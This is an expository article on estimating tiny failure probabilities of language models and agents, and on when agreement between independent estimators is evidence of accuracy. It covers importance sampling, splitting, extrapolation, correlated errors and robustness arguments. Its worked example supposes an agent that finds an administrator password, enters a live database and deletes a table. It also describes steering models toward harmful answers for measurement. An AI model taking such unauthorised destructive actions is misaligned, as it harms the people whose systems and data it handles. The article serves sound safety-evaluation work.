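# Agreement between independent rare-event estimators as evidence of their accuracy

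## Why would anyone compare several estimates of a rare failure?

Rare-event estimation is the branch of statistics that deals with probabilities too small to measure by waiting for the event and counting. It has long been used in physics, chemistry and engineering, and in the past few years researchers have applied it to AI models, especially large language models. A language model's output is partly random, so one request can produce a safe answer thousands of times and a harmful one once. Researchers want to know the target probability, which is the exact chance of a defined failure for a specified model, prompt distribution and environment. Usually nobody knows its true value, so the only available check on one estimate is another estimate made by a different method.

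An agent (an AI model that carries out tasks with tools) that handles ten million tasks a day, with a one-in-ten-million chance of a serious failure on each, will fail about once a day. These volumes are realistic. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, at which a behavior with probability 10⁻⁶ occurs thousands of times daily. Tests before release are far smaller. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays real conversations with an unreleased model, and acknowledges that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 9.5%.

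### What it costs to count failures

Plain Monte Carlo estimates the failure probability directly, by running the model n times as it is, counting the failures and dividing by n. If the true probability is p, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative standard error, which for small p is about 1/√(np), so it depends only on the expected number of failures, np. A relative standard error of 10% takes about a hundred failures. At p = 10⁻⁷ that means about 10⁹ runs, or a hundred days of the agent's entire traffic, and even a relative standard error of 50% takes 40 million runs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does the same calculation for p = 10⁻⁵ and gets ten million runs for a standard error of 10⁻⁶.

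Most tests for rare failures find none, but a clean result still gives an upper bound on the failure probability p. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n, so zero failures in n runs puts p below roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. After a million clean runs, p could therefore still be 3 × 10⁻⁶, which would mean thirty failures a day for the agent above. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that once p is smaller than 1/n, the observed rate is almost always zero, so it can't be used to distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* warns that even billions of samples might not contain a single case of catastrophic behavior.

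Brute-force sampling works for the less rare failures, but it requires many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its default output. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. That took about three million outputs for one small model. Even then, a request with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ would have produced only one failure on average, so the estimate of that probability would have a relative standard error of 100%.

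### Three ways around the cost

Importance sampling draws its runs from a proposal, an altered model that fails more often, and then multiplies each failure by an importance weight that corrects for the change in its probability. Angell and colleagues make their proposal by adding a vector that pushes the model toward harmful answers to its internal activations. They report estimates of probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. With that many samples, plain Monte Carlo would return zero about 95% of the time.

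Multilevel splitting copies the partial runs that seem closer to failure according to a progress score, and multiplies the conditional probabilities of getting from each stage to the next. Liu and colleagues use a variant, weighted ensemble sampling, which divides each partial run's probability weight among the copies that replace it.

Extreme-value extrapolation fits a curve to the largest risks in a modest sample of prompts and uses it to estimate the risks that a much larger sample would contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast risks among tens of thousands of prompts from a sample of hundreds.

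### Bias, variance and the appeal of a second method

An estimator's bias is the difference between its average over endless repeats and the target probability. Its variance measures how widely single repeats scatter around that average. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so an estimator is accurate only if both are small.

An unbiased estimator is correct on average, but its individual estimates can all be far off. Plain Monte Carlo is unbiased. For one story prompt that Liu and colleagues gave to a small model, the probability of a toxic continuation was about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, and each method under comparison was allowed 14,336 samples. With that many samples, plain Monte Carlo would return zero about 84% of the time, and otherwise at least 7 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than five times too high. Even the reference value in this test, from just over a million plain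 runs, rests on about 13 failures and has a relative standard error near 28%. Liu and colleagues prove that weighted ensemble sampling is also unbiased, whatever progress score it uses, but the score has a large effect on the variance. When they grouped partial runs at random, 91% of the repeats gave an estimate of zero.

A developer can see variance by repeating the estimate, but bias is harder to see because every repeat has it. For example, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, generate rare texts with a chain of small edits, accepting or rejecting each one. A chain that stops too early has not yet reached the distribution it is meant to sample, which biases its estimates. Longer chains reduce both bias and variance, whereas more chains reduce only the variance, so a hundred short chains could give a wrong value with a narrow error bar.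 When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their chains, some estimates far out in the tail changed by nearly as much as their own value. They judged that those estimates probably had the right order of magnitude.

Comparing an estimate with a reference probability, a trusted value obtained separately, would reveal undetected bias. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, observe that ordinary sampling can't supply such values in realistic deployment, since estimating them is the very problem at hand. A second estimator can serve as a check instead. Importance sampling can go wrong because its proposal rarely produces some kinds of failure, and extrapolation can go wrong because the curve has the wrong shape. If two methods go wrong for unrelated reasons, there is no particular reason for them to produce the same wrong number,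 so agreement between them is some evidence that both are near the truth.

The argument depends heavily on the word "unrelated", and Liu and colleagues report a case where the argument fails. They ran two proposal-based methods to estimate how often a model's story would score at least 5 on a toxicity scale, then reused the same samples for a wider definition of failure, a score of at least 3. The two estimates for the wider definition were 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.21 × 10⁻⁴, which are 7% apart. Plain Monte Carlo with over a million runs gave 2.89 × 10⁻⁴, based on about 300 failures. Both methods were about 60% too low because they had concentrated their samples on the narrower failure and had too few of the milder cases.

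### Four quantities that all pass for "the failure probability"

Agreement between two estimates can be evidence of their accuracy only if both estimate the same probability. The literature on language models contains at least four different target probabilities.

One quantity is the elicitation probability, the chance that a fixed prompt produces the failure when the model is sampled once. Angell et al., Liu et al. and Dorman et al. all estimate it. Angell et al. find that harmless-looking rewordings of a request can shift this probability by several orders of magnitude, and they call an estimate for a single prompt a poor proxy for behavior in deployment.

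Another is the average of the elicitation probability over a distribution of prompts. Wu and Hilton estimate such an average in a simplified setting where the model always outputs its most likely next token. Each prompt then either always or never causes a failure, so the average is the share of prompts that do. Williams and colleagues estimate averages over real ChatGPT traffic. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) average over artificial prompts. They build these by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, and they ask readers to treat the results "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". There is no reason to expect averages over such different prompts to match, even if both are exactly right.

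Jones and colleagues forecast two more quantities. The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among n prompts, which matters if an attacker can find the best prompt and reuse it. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once. If the prompts have elicitation probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the aggregate risk equals 1 − (1−q₁)(1−q₂)…(1−qₙ).

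Of these, the average and the chance of at least one failure convert into each other easily. If every use draws its prompt independently from the same distribution, and p is the average over that distribution, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ. For the agent with p = 10⁻⁷:

- one million uses give a chance of 9.5%;
- ten million uses, a single day, give 63%;
- thirty million uses, three days, give 95%.

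A developer who wants at most a 1% chance of any failure in a day needs p to be about 10⁻⁹. The expected number of failures is np, which approximates the chance of at least one failure only when np is well below 1. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues appear to give the probability of a failure in a million queries, at 10⁻⁶ each, as about 1. The expected number of failures is 1, but the chance of at least one is 63%. The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If many users send the same risky prompt on the same day, failures cluster, and the formula overstates the chance that a given day has any.

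The worst prompt's risk can't be calculated from the average alone, because it depends on how the risk is spread across prompts. The table compares two invented models with the same average. In one, every prompt has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁷. In the other, one prompt in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of 1% and the rest never fail.

| Quantity | Risk spread evenly | Risk concentrated |
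|---|---|---|
| One fixed prompt | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻² for one prompt in 100,000, otherwise 0 |
| Average over prompts | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Worst prompt among ten million | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻² |
| At least one failure in ten million uses | 63% | 63% |

A developer who looked only at averages could not tell these models apart, although their worst prompts differ by a factor of 100,000. Testing a thousand prompts from the concentrated model would not help much, because there is a 99% chance that the sample would contain no risky prompts and so provide no basis for extrapolation.

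The definition of failure must also match. In the toxicity test above, lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 raised the reference probability more than sixfold, from 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. Kim and colleagues count a failure only when the majority vote over several answers to a math problem is wrong, which is a different event from a single wrong answer.

When the targets differ, a match can be misleading. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 prompts have an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁷ and the remaining one has a probability of 1%. The average is then about 10⁻⁵, or a hundred failures a day for the agent with ten million tasks. One team applies importance sampling to a single ordinary prompt and correctly gets 10⁻⁷. Another team applies multilevel splitting to the whole distribution of prompts, but none of its runs starts from a risky prompt, so it also gets 10⁻⁷. The second team's estimate is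 a hundred times too low, but the match makes it look correct. If the first team had averaged its estimates over the same distribution, with the risky prompts properly represented, the two results would have differed by a factor of a hundred.

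## How does each method get a tiny probability from a modest number of runs?

Importance sampling, multilevel splitting and extreme-value extrapolation all measure something more common than the failure, then calculate the failure's probability from it. An invented example with a known answer shows the arithmetic and what agreement looks like when all three methods work.

Suppose a company gives an agent a routine task on a test database. The agent can cause a serious failure only by completing three stages in order: it finds an administrator's password in a log file, uses it to enter the live database, and deletes a table there. The agent has a 0.01 probability of completing each stage once it has completed any earlier ones, so the target probability is 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 33 million runs for a relative standard error of 17%.

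### Importance sampling

The developer draws n runs from the proposal, has the judge mark the failures, and averages their importance weights:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(yᵢ) f(yᵢ), with w(y) = P(y)/Q(y)

P(y) is the probability of the run y under the original model, Q(y) is its probability under the proposal, and f(y) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the proposal produces a particular run a thousand times as often as the original model does, that run gets a weight of 1/1,000, so on average it contributes its original probability. This makes the estimate unbiased, provided the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can. If it can't, the estimate is too low on average, however many runs the developer adds.

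A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The weight is therefore a product too:

w(y) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) / Q(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Long outputs make this product unstable. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

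For the database agent, a proposal could raise the probability of each stage from 0.01 to 0.5 and change nothing else. The agent would then fail in 0.5³ = 12.5% of runs, and each failure would have a weight of (0.01/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the two gives the original failure probability of 10⁻⁶. A thousand runs would contain about 125 failures and give a relative standard error of 8%, and about 240 runs would be enough for 17%.

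So few runs are enough because every failure has the same weight. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts. Divided by the square of the target probability, it is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

where r is the share of the proposal's runs that fail, and χ² measures how unevenly the weights spread among the failures. (It equals the square of their standard deviation divided by their mean.) In the example r is 0.125, so the first term is 7, and χ² is zero. If the standard deviation of the weights were three times their mean, χ² would be 9 and the second term would be 72. The developer would then need 11 times as many runs for the same precision, even though the proposal failed just as often.

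A perfect proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model does. Every weight would then equal the target probability, and a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this proposal without already knowing that probability, so researchers look for approximations.

Angell and colleagues steer a model toward harmful answers, then bring it back toward the original in two ways. One is to mix the two models at every token, with a share α from the original. The ratio for a token then can't exceed 1/α, so the proposal can produce anything that the original can. The weights can still be large, since with α at one half, the upper limit for a hundred tokens is 2¹⁰⁰. The other way is to use the steered model only for the opening tokens and the original model for the rest. After the switch, the proposal and the original give each token the same probability,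 so each later ratio is 1 and doesn't add to the spread of the weights.

A grid search on a tenth of the prompts sets the steering strength, α and the switching point. Settings score better if they give high probability to the harmful answers already found, with each answer weighted by its importance. Kinds of failure that never turn up in this search don't affect the choice. The same proposal is then used for every prompt.

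Yang and colleagues change the model's parameters instead. Their procedure repeats a short loop:

1. Draw a batch of outputs from the current proposal.
2. Adjust the parameters to raise a surrogate, a smooth progress score that tends to go up as failures become more likely.
3. In the same adjustment, penalize next-token probabilities that move far from those of the original model.
4. Strengthen the penalty if the importance weights have become too uneven, and relax it if they are more even than necessary.

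After training, a fresh set of outputs from the final proposal gives the estimate. The surrogate doesn't have to match the failure exactly. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then issues a destructive command, the surrogate might be the probability of the command alone. Such a broad surrogate wastes some samples on harmless runs, which the judge counts as zero. A narrow surrogate is worse, because it can leave whole groups of failures with very little probability under the proposal. Those failures rarely appear in a sample, and have huge weights when they do.

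An agent's run also includes text that the model didn't write, such as a user's replies or a tool's output. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies, but they give a formula for longer conversations in which a simulator plays the user. The weight contains ratios only for the model's own turns. The user's turns cancel because, after the same conversation so far, the simulator gives each possible reply the same probability under both models. Tool outputs cancel for the same reason. Because of this cancellation, the weights can't correct an unrealistic simulator, and the result is the failure probability in the simulated world.

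### Multilevel splitting

*Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation* (L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin, 2006) describes importance sampling and splitting as the two main ways to make rare events more frequent in a simulation. Splitting leaves the model unchanged and changes how many copies of each partial run continue. Kahn and Harris described splitting in 1951 for simulated particles, where a particle that entered a more important region became two, each with half the original weight.

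The method rests on an identity. If a run can't fail without first completing stages 1 to k in order, and the last stage is the failure itself, then

p = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(stage k | stage k−1)

Each factor is much larger than p, so each is much easier to measure. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999) analyzes a version of splitting in which every run that reaches a new stage splits into R copies, which continue independently. The estimate is the number of failures at the end divided by the largest number that could have occurred.

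With the database agent, 10,000 runs produce about 100 that find the password. Splitting each of these into 100 copies restores the total to 10,000, of which about 100 enter the live database. Splitting those the same way gives 10,000 again, and about 100 of these delete a table. At most 10,000 × 100 × 100 = 10⁸ failures were possible, so the estimate is 100/10⁸ = 10⁻⁶. Each stage's probability rests on about 100 successes and has a relative standard error of about 10%. The three errors are independent, so the estimate's relative standard error is about 10% × √3, or 17%. The calculation uses 30,000 partial runs. Plain Monte Carlo with 30,000 complete runs would give an estimate of zero 97% of the time.

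Glasserman and colleagues show that R, the number of copies, should be about one divided by the stage probability, or 100 in this example, to keep the number of runs roughly constant. With 10 copies, the 10,000 initial runs would produce only about one failure by the end, and with 200 copies the last stage would need 40,000 runs. If R stays above 100 at every stage, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of stages.

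Many failures have no natural stages, but thresholds on a progress score can create them. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) choose the thresholds during the calculation. They draw N random inputs to a network, score how close each comes to violating a safety property, and set the threshold so that a fixed share, such as the top 10%, lies above it. They discard the rest, refill the population with copies of the survivors, and repeat until the threshold reaches an actual violation. Six rounds at 10% give an estimated probability of 10⁻⁶. If the database agent had a score fine enough for six levels, each with a probability of 0.1, then 5,000 independent runs per level would reduce the relative standard error from 17% to 10% for the same total number of runs.

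Webb and colleagues need an extra step because their networks are deterministic, so two copies of an input would always give identical results. They move each copy at random, accepting or rejecting each move in a way that preserves the correct distribution above the threshold. They also stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, because the procedure would never end if violations were impossible.

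Parulekar and Liu apply the same scheme to a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes from a prompt. Unlike importance sampling over prompts, their method doesn't require the probability of each prompt. But they fit a smooth distribution to a sample of activations and explore that instead of the true distribution. Ideal splitting would give an unbiased estimate of the failure probability under the fitted distribution. That probability differs from the target probability to the extent that the fit is poor in the far tail.

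### When is it safe to multiply the stages?

Copies of a partial run must preserve everything that could affect what happens next: the text so far, the agent's memory, and the state of its files and tools. If they do, the chance of passing a stage can depend on the run's history without biasing the estimate. Glasserman and colleagues assume in their simplest model that this chance doesn't depend on history, but they need that assumption to work out how efficient splitting is, not to keep the estimate unbiased.

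As a shortcut, some safety evaluations start the agent from a prepared state at each milestone, measure the success rate there, and multiply the rates. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose a hidden variable is "on" with probability r at the start of a run, and every attempt succeeds if it is on and fails if it is off. Tests from fresh prepared states give a success rate of r at each of two milestones, so the product is r², but the true probability of completing the whole task is r.

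With three stages and r = 0.01, the prepared-state calculation would give 10⁻⁶ when the true probability is 10⁻², which is too low by a factor of 10,000. Splitting with real copies would give the correct estimate of 10⁻², because about 100 of the 10,000 runs would pass the first stage, the variable would be on in all of their copies, and every copy would go on to fail.

Retries can also change the probability of completing the task. In the example, the agent gets one attempt at each stage, and the run ends if an attempt fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider agents with a fixed budget of attempts, each at one milestone. For three milestones with probability 0.01 and a budget of ten attempts, their bound on the chance of completing the task is 8 × 10⁻⁶ if a failed attempt sends the agent back to the start, and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ if the agent keeps its progress. The stage probabilities are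 the same in both cases, so a developer who multiplies them without modeling the retries has estimated a different target probability.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

Weighted ensemble sampling keeps the number of partial runs fixed and gives each one a probability weight. Liu and colleagues start N empty responses to a prompt, each with weight 1/N, and pause at regular checkpoints as the model writes. Between one checkpoint and the next, the algorithm has three steps:

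1. **Propagate.** The original model extends every partial response. The weights stay the same.
2. **Bin.** A progress score sorts the partial responses into groups that seem to have similar chances of ending in failure.
3. **Resample.** Each occupied bin receives a roughly equal share of the N places. The algorithm fills a bin's places by drawing from the responses already in it, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and divides the bin's total weight equally among the copies.

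After the last checkpoint the model finishes the responses, and the estimate is the total weight of those that the judge marks as failures.

Suppose the developer uses 10,000 places for the database agent, with one bin for runs that have completed every stage so far and one for the rest. After the first stage, about 100 runs have the password, with a total weight of 0.01. Resampling turns them into 5,000 copies weighing 2 × 10⁻⁶ each. About 50 of these copies enter the live database, and resampling turns those 50 into 5,000 copies weighing 2 × 10⁻⁸ each. About 50 of the new copies delete a table, with a total weight of 10⁻⁶.

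The relative standard error is about 22%, slightly worse than the 17% from ordinary splitting, because half of the places go to runs that can no longer fail. In a real model the low-scoring bins are less wasteful, because the score may be wrong for the runs in them, and their places keep some runs going that selection by score alone would have dropped.

The score can't bias the estimate, because resampling preserves each response's expected weight. If a bin of total weight W receives k places, a response of weight w in that bin gets k × w/W copies on average, each weighing W/k, so its expected total weight is still w. A poor score does add variance, because it puts promising and hopeless responses in the same bins, and whether the few promising ones survive each resampling is then largely luck.

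The ideal score would be the probability that a partial response ends in failure. Before the first token, this is the target probability, so computing the ideal score includes solving the original problem. Yang and colleagues note that a small model such as GPT-2 can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token sequences, which rules out summing over all possible endings.

Liu and colleagues use two substitutes. Early in a response, when the text rarely contains anything toxic, they group partial responses by the model's internal activations. Later they switch to the toxicity classifier that also serves as the judge. Neither requires extra training, but using the activations requires access to the model's internals.

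### Extreme-value extrapolation

Importance sampling and splitting both produce examples of the failure. Extrapolation can work without one, because it infers the far tail of a distribution from the part that a sample has reached. It therefore uses only a small part of the sample. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that such estimators rely on a number of observations k far smaller than the sample size n.

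The Gumbel-tail method of Jones and colleagues takes the ten largest. It works as follows:

1. Draw m prompts from the distribution expected in deployment, and find the elicitation probability q of each.
2. Convert each q to a score, ψ = −log(−log q), using natural logarithms. The score rises with q and can take any value, so every score on an extrapolated line converts back to a valid probability.
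3. For the ten highest scores, plot the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of prompts that score at least ψ, against ψ. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, by least squares.
4. To forecast the worst of n prompts, find the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and the forecast is q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The formula for ψ(n) printed in the paper has the wrong sign on b, but the line before it leads to the version above.

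Because of the double logarithm, a straight line means that if q is written as 10⁻ˣ, x shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its previous value. Shrinking it by the same factor again gives 2.67, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is about 2 × 10⁻³. For the worst of 100,000, the exponent is 1.78 and the forecast is about 1.7%.

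The same line gives the aggregate risk over n prompts. Jones and colleagues simulate n prompts, taking elicitation probabilities from the fitted line for the top 1/m of the distribution and from the observed sample for the rest, and then combine the simulated values.

A theorem about maxima supports using a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution after suitable rescaling. One of these is the Gumbel distribution. If its location is μ and its scale is β, the chance of exceeding a high score ψ is approximately exp(−(ψ − μ)/β), so the logarithm of that chance is approximately a straight line in ψ with slope −1/β.

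The theorem doesn't determine which of the three types applies to language models. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with training, in which the logarithm of a model's average error falls steadily as the logarithm of the computing power used increases. They suggest that searching more prompts for the worst one is also a kind of optimization, so it may follow a similar law. This analogy is a reason to try the Gumbel, but data are needed to check whether it fits.

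The method also requires that the prompts come from the same distribution as those in deployment, and that the ten highest scores already lie in the region where the points follow a straight line. With only ten points, a few unusual prompts can tilt the line. A later section compares the forecasts with larger samples.

Step 1 can be difficult because elicitation probabilities can themselves be tiny. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues define the failure as one specific sentence, whose probability they can calculate in a single pass through the model. This excludes every other wording of the same harmful information. They also try repeated sampling, which takes far more computation, and suggest importance sampling as a way to reduce it. Angell and colleagues offer their own estimates to fill this gap. An extrapolation from those estimates would carry over any error from the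 proposal distribution, so it could not independently check importance sampling.

The database agent has only one prompt, so the full method doesn't apply, but the straight-line extrapolation does. The score is the number of stages completed. In a million ordinary runs, about 10,000 complete at least one stage and about 100 complete at least two, which gives shares of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴. On a logarithmic scale, a line through these two points reaches 10⁻⁶ at three stages. The relative standard error is about 20%, mostly because only about 100 runs complete at least two stages. Counting failures in the same million runs would give a relative standard error of about 100%.

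### Why the three answers match

All three methods give the correct probability, 10⁻⁶. Several features of the example make this possible, and a developer could not assume that a real model has any of them.

There is only one failure route, and each method covers it. The proposal raises the probability of exactly the three stages on that route, so every failure has the same weight. The progress score counts the same three stages, so it never discards a run that was more likely to fail than its score suggested. A later section shows what happens to the estimates when there is a second route.

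Every run that reaches a stage also has the same chance of completing it, with no hidden variable making some runs far more dangerous than others. Even the shortcut with prepared states would therefore have given the right product.

Extrapolation also requires the third stage to be exactly as hard as the first two. If the third stage's probability were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the target probability would be 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling and splitting would both find this, because they produce runs that go through the third stage. The extrapolated line would still give 10⁻⁶, because it uses only the first two stages. This disagreement would alert the developer to the tenfold error in the extrapolation.

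The methods estimate the same quantity, with the same prompt, definition of failure and retry rule. In the example, we also assume that the judge and the database behave as they would in deployment.

The three methods are not independent in this example, because they all describe the failure as the same three stages in a fixed order. That description happens to be complete, so sharing it does no harm. If it left out a route to failure, the omission could affect all three estimates.

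The table lists the components that each method needs. An error in a component can affect every estimate that uses it.

| Component | Importance sampling | Multilevel splitting | Extreme-value extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress score | Optional; can guide the search for a proposal | Essential; decides which partial runs to copy | Essential; the line extends the tail of the score |
| Proposal | Essential | Not needed | Needed only if importance sampling supplies the elicitation probabilities |
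| Model likelihoods | Essential, for both the original model and the proposal | Not needed when copying partial runs | Optional; a quick way to score one fixed output |
| Prompt set | One prompt, or a sample for an average over prompts | One prompt, or a sample for an average over prompts | Essential; must come from the deployment distribution |
| Environment (for agents) | Must respond in the same way to both models | Must allow exact copies in the middle of a run | Must match deployment |
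| Judge | Essential | Essential | Essential, unless the failure is one fixed output |

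## When does agreement make it more likely that the estimates are right?

The three estimates for the database agent matched because all three were correct. A developer who tests a real model sees only the match, which could come from accurate methods or from methods with the same fault. The developer can weigh these two explanations with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The first step is to divide the chance that the estimates would agree if accurate by the chance that they would agree if wrong. Multiplying the earlier odds of accuracy by this ratio gives the new odds.

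### How much is a match worth?

Suppose a developer has two estimates from different methods and thinks there is a 0.6 probability that both are accurate, meaning that they differ from the target probability only by sampling noise. Otherwise, at least one method has a large bias, and we call the pair wrong. The developer decides in advance that the estimates agree if they are within a factor of 1.5 of each other. If each accurate estimate has a relative standard error of 17%, as in the splitting example, an accurate pair agrees about 90% of the time. If separate errors scatter the estimates evenly over seven orders of magnitude, a wrong pair agrees about 5% of the time.

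The ratio is 0.9/0.05, or 18, so a match is strong evidence:

P(accurate | agreement) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.96

The two estimates in a wrong pair can also share an error, such as a failure route that both methods miss. Suppose that half of the wrong pairs share an error, and that these pairs agree as often as accurate ones do. Wrong pairs then agree 47.5% of the time, the ratio drops to 1.9, and a match raises the probability of accuracy only to 0.74. If nine tenths of the wrong pairs share an error, a match barely raises that probability.

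| Share of wrong pairs with a shared error | Chance that a wrong pair agrees | Probability of accuracy after a match | Probability of accuracy after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Half | 47.5% | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Nine tenths | 81.5% | 0.62 | 0.45 |

A match leaves the probability that the estimates are right above 0.9 only if shared errors account for less than about 12% of wrong pairs. The developer can't determine this share from the estimates, so they have to judge it from how the methods work.

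When shared errors account for half of the wrong pairs, a mismatch is much stronger evidence than a match. It lowers the probability of accuracy from 0.6 to 0.22, because accurate pairs rarely disagree, but it doesn't show which method is wrong.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when it is defined loosely. If the developer accepted any gap up to a factor of ten, accurate pairs would nearly always agree, but about 27% of wrong pairs with separate errors would agree too. Even without any shared errors, a match would raise the probability that the estimates are right only to 0.85.

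### Correlated errors

The log error of an estimate is its distance from the target probability in powers of ten, with a minus sign if the estimate is too low. An estimate of 10⁻⁷ for a target probability of 10⁻⁶ has a log error of −1. Suppose that, over many estimation problems, the log errors of two methods average zero, each with variance σ², and have correlation ρ. The gap between the two estimates, also in powers of ten, then has

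variance = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

A higher correlation makes the estimates agree more closely without making either more accurate. If σ is 0.5, each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of about 3. The typical gap between the two is a factor of 5 when ρ is 0, 2 when ρ is 0.8, and 1.2 when ρ is 0.99. In the toxicity test by Liu and colleagues, the two estimates matched but were both far too low, with log errors of −0.41 and −0.38.

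Comparing the two methods on more problems doesn't solve this. A pair with σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0 has the same gap variance, 0.02, as a pair with σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.96, but the typical error is a factor of 1.3 for the first pair and 3.2 for the second. To tell them apart, the developer needs reference probabilities or an independent reason to believe that ρ is small.

If the developer already knew σ and ρ, and the errors followed a normal distribution, the developer could learn nothing about the accuracy of the average from the size of the gap. The difference between two errors with equal variances is uncorrelated with their sum, because the covariance is σ² − σ² = 0. A small gap is useful only because the developer doesn't know how accurate the methods are. It makes a small σ more likely, but also a large ρ.

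Correlation also limits what a developer gains by averaging. The average of k estimates has a log error with variance σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, so the k estimates are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For three estimates this is 3/(1 + 2ρ), or about 1.15 when ρ is 0.8. Even an unlimited number of estimates with that correlation would be worth only 1.25 independent ones. A developer who ignored the correlation and calculated a standard error from the spread of the three estimates would typically get a value 3.6 times too small.

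### New samples, same assumptions

The log error of an estimate has roughly three parts: a bias that both methods share, a bias specific to one method, and sampling noise. Drawing separate random samples for each method makes only the noise independent, and the methods may still share the same assumptions.

More computing power can therefore improve the agreement much more than the accuracy. Suppose the shared bias and the sampling noise each have a standard deviation of 0.3 powers of ten, and neither method has a bias of its own. The correlation is 0.5, and both the typical gap and the typical error are a factor of about 2.7. Taking 100 times as many samples reduces the noise to 0.03 and raises the correlation to 0.99. The typical gap falls to a factor of 1.1, but the typical error is still a factor of 2.

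Two methods can also share samples but differ in their assumptions. For example, a developer could fit two differently shaped curves to the elicitation probabilities of the same thousand prompts. Matching forecasts would be some evidence that the result doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, although an unlucky sample would skew both fits.

### Independent lies

Population biologists faced a similar problem in the 1960s. The full equations for an ecosystem had too many unknowns to measure or solve, so every usable model left out a great deal. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommended studying the same problem with several models that make different simplifications. If the models lead to similar results, those results are probably not due to any one simplification.

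Levins also described two models that agree for a bad reason. A standard equation for population growth is

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population, r is its intrinsic growth rate, and K is the number that the environment can support. One can derive from it that a higher growth rate leads to a smaller average population. A model of many predators and prey, which doesn't contain K, gives the same result. Levins traced the match to a property of r that nobody had intended. A higher r speeds up growth when the population is small, but it also speeds up the crash when the population is too large. Real species may not behave this way. With an extra term −px for outside predation, the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which goes up with r, so the conclusion is reversed.

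In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, the philosopher William Wimsatt (1981) applied the idea to measurements, experiments and theories as well as models. He called a result robust if several independent methods all produce it. If each of m methods has a probability p₀ of being wrong, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them are wrong is p₀ᵐ. Three such methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in a thousand cases. Wimsatt warned that scientists often assume this independence without good evidence, which leads to "illusory robustness".

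Wimsatt's main example is group selection, in which natural selection favors some groups of organisms over others. Twelve mathematical models nearly all implied that it rarely matters in nature. The biologist Michael Wade then found in experiments with flour beetles that it could overpower selection between individuals. He also found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of them, and five models contained all five. One assumption was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, although differences in reproduction affect selection much more. Biologists on both sides of the debate had built the models, so having separate teams with different opinions had not prevented the shared error. Wimsatt blamed habits of reasoning common to the whole field.

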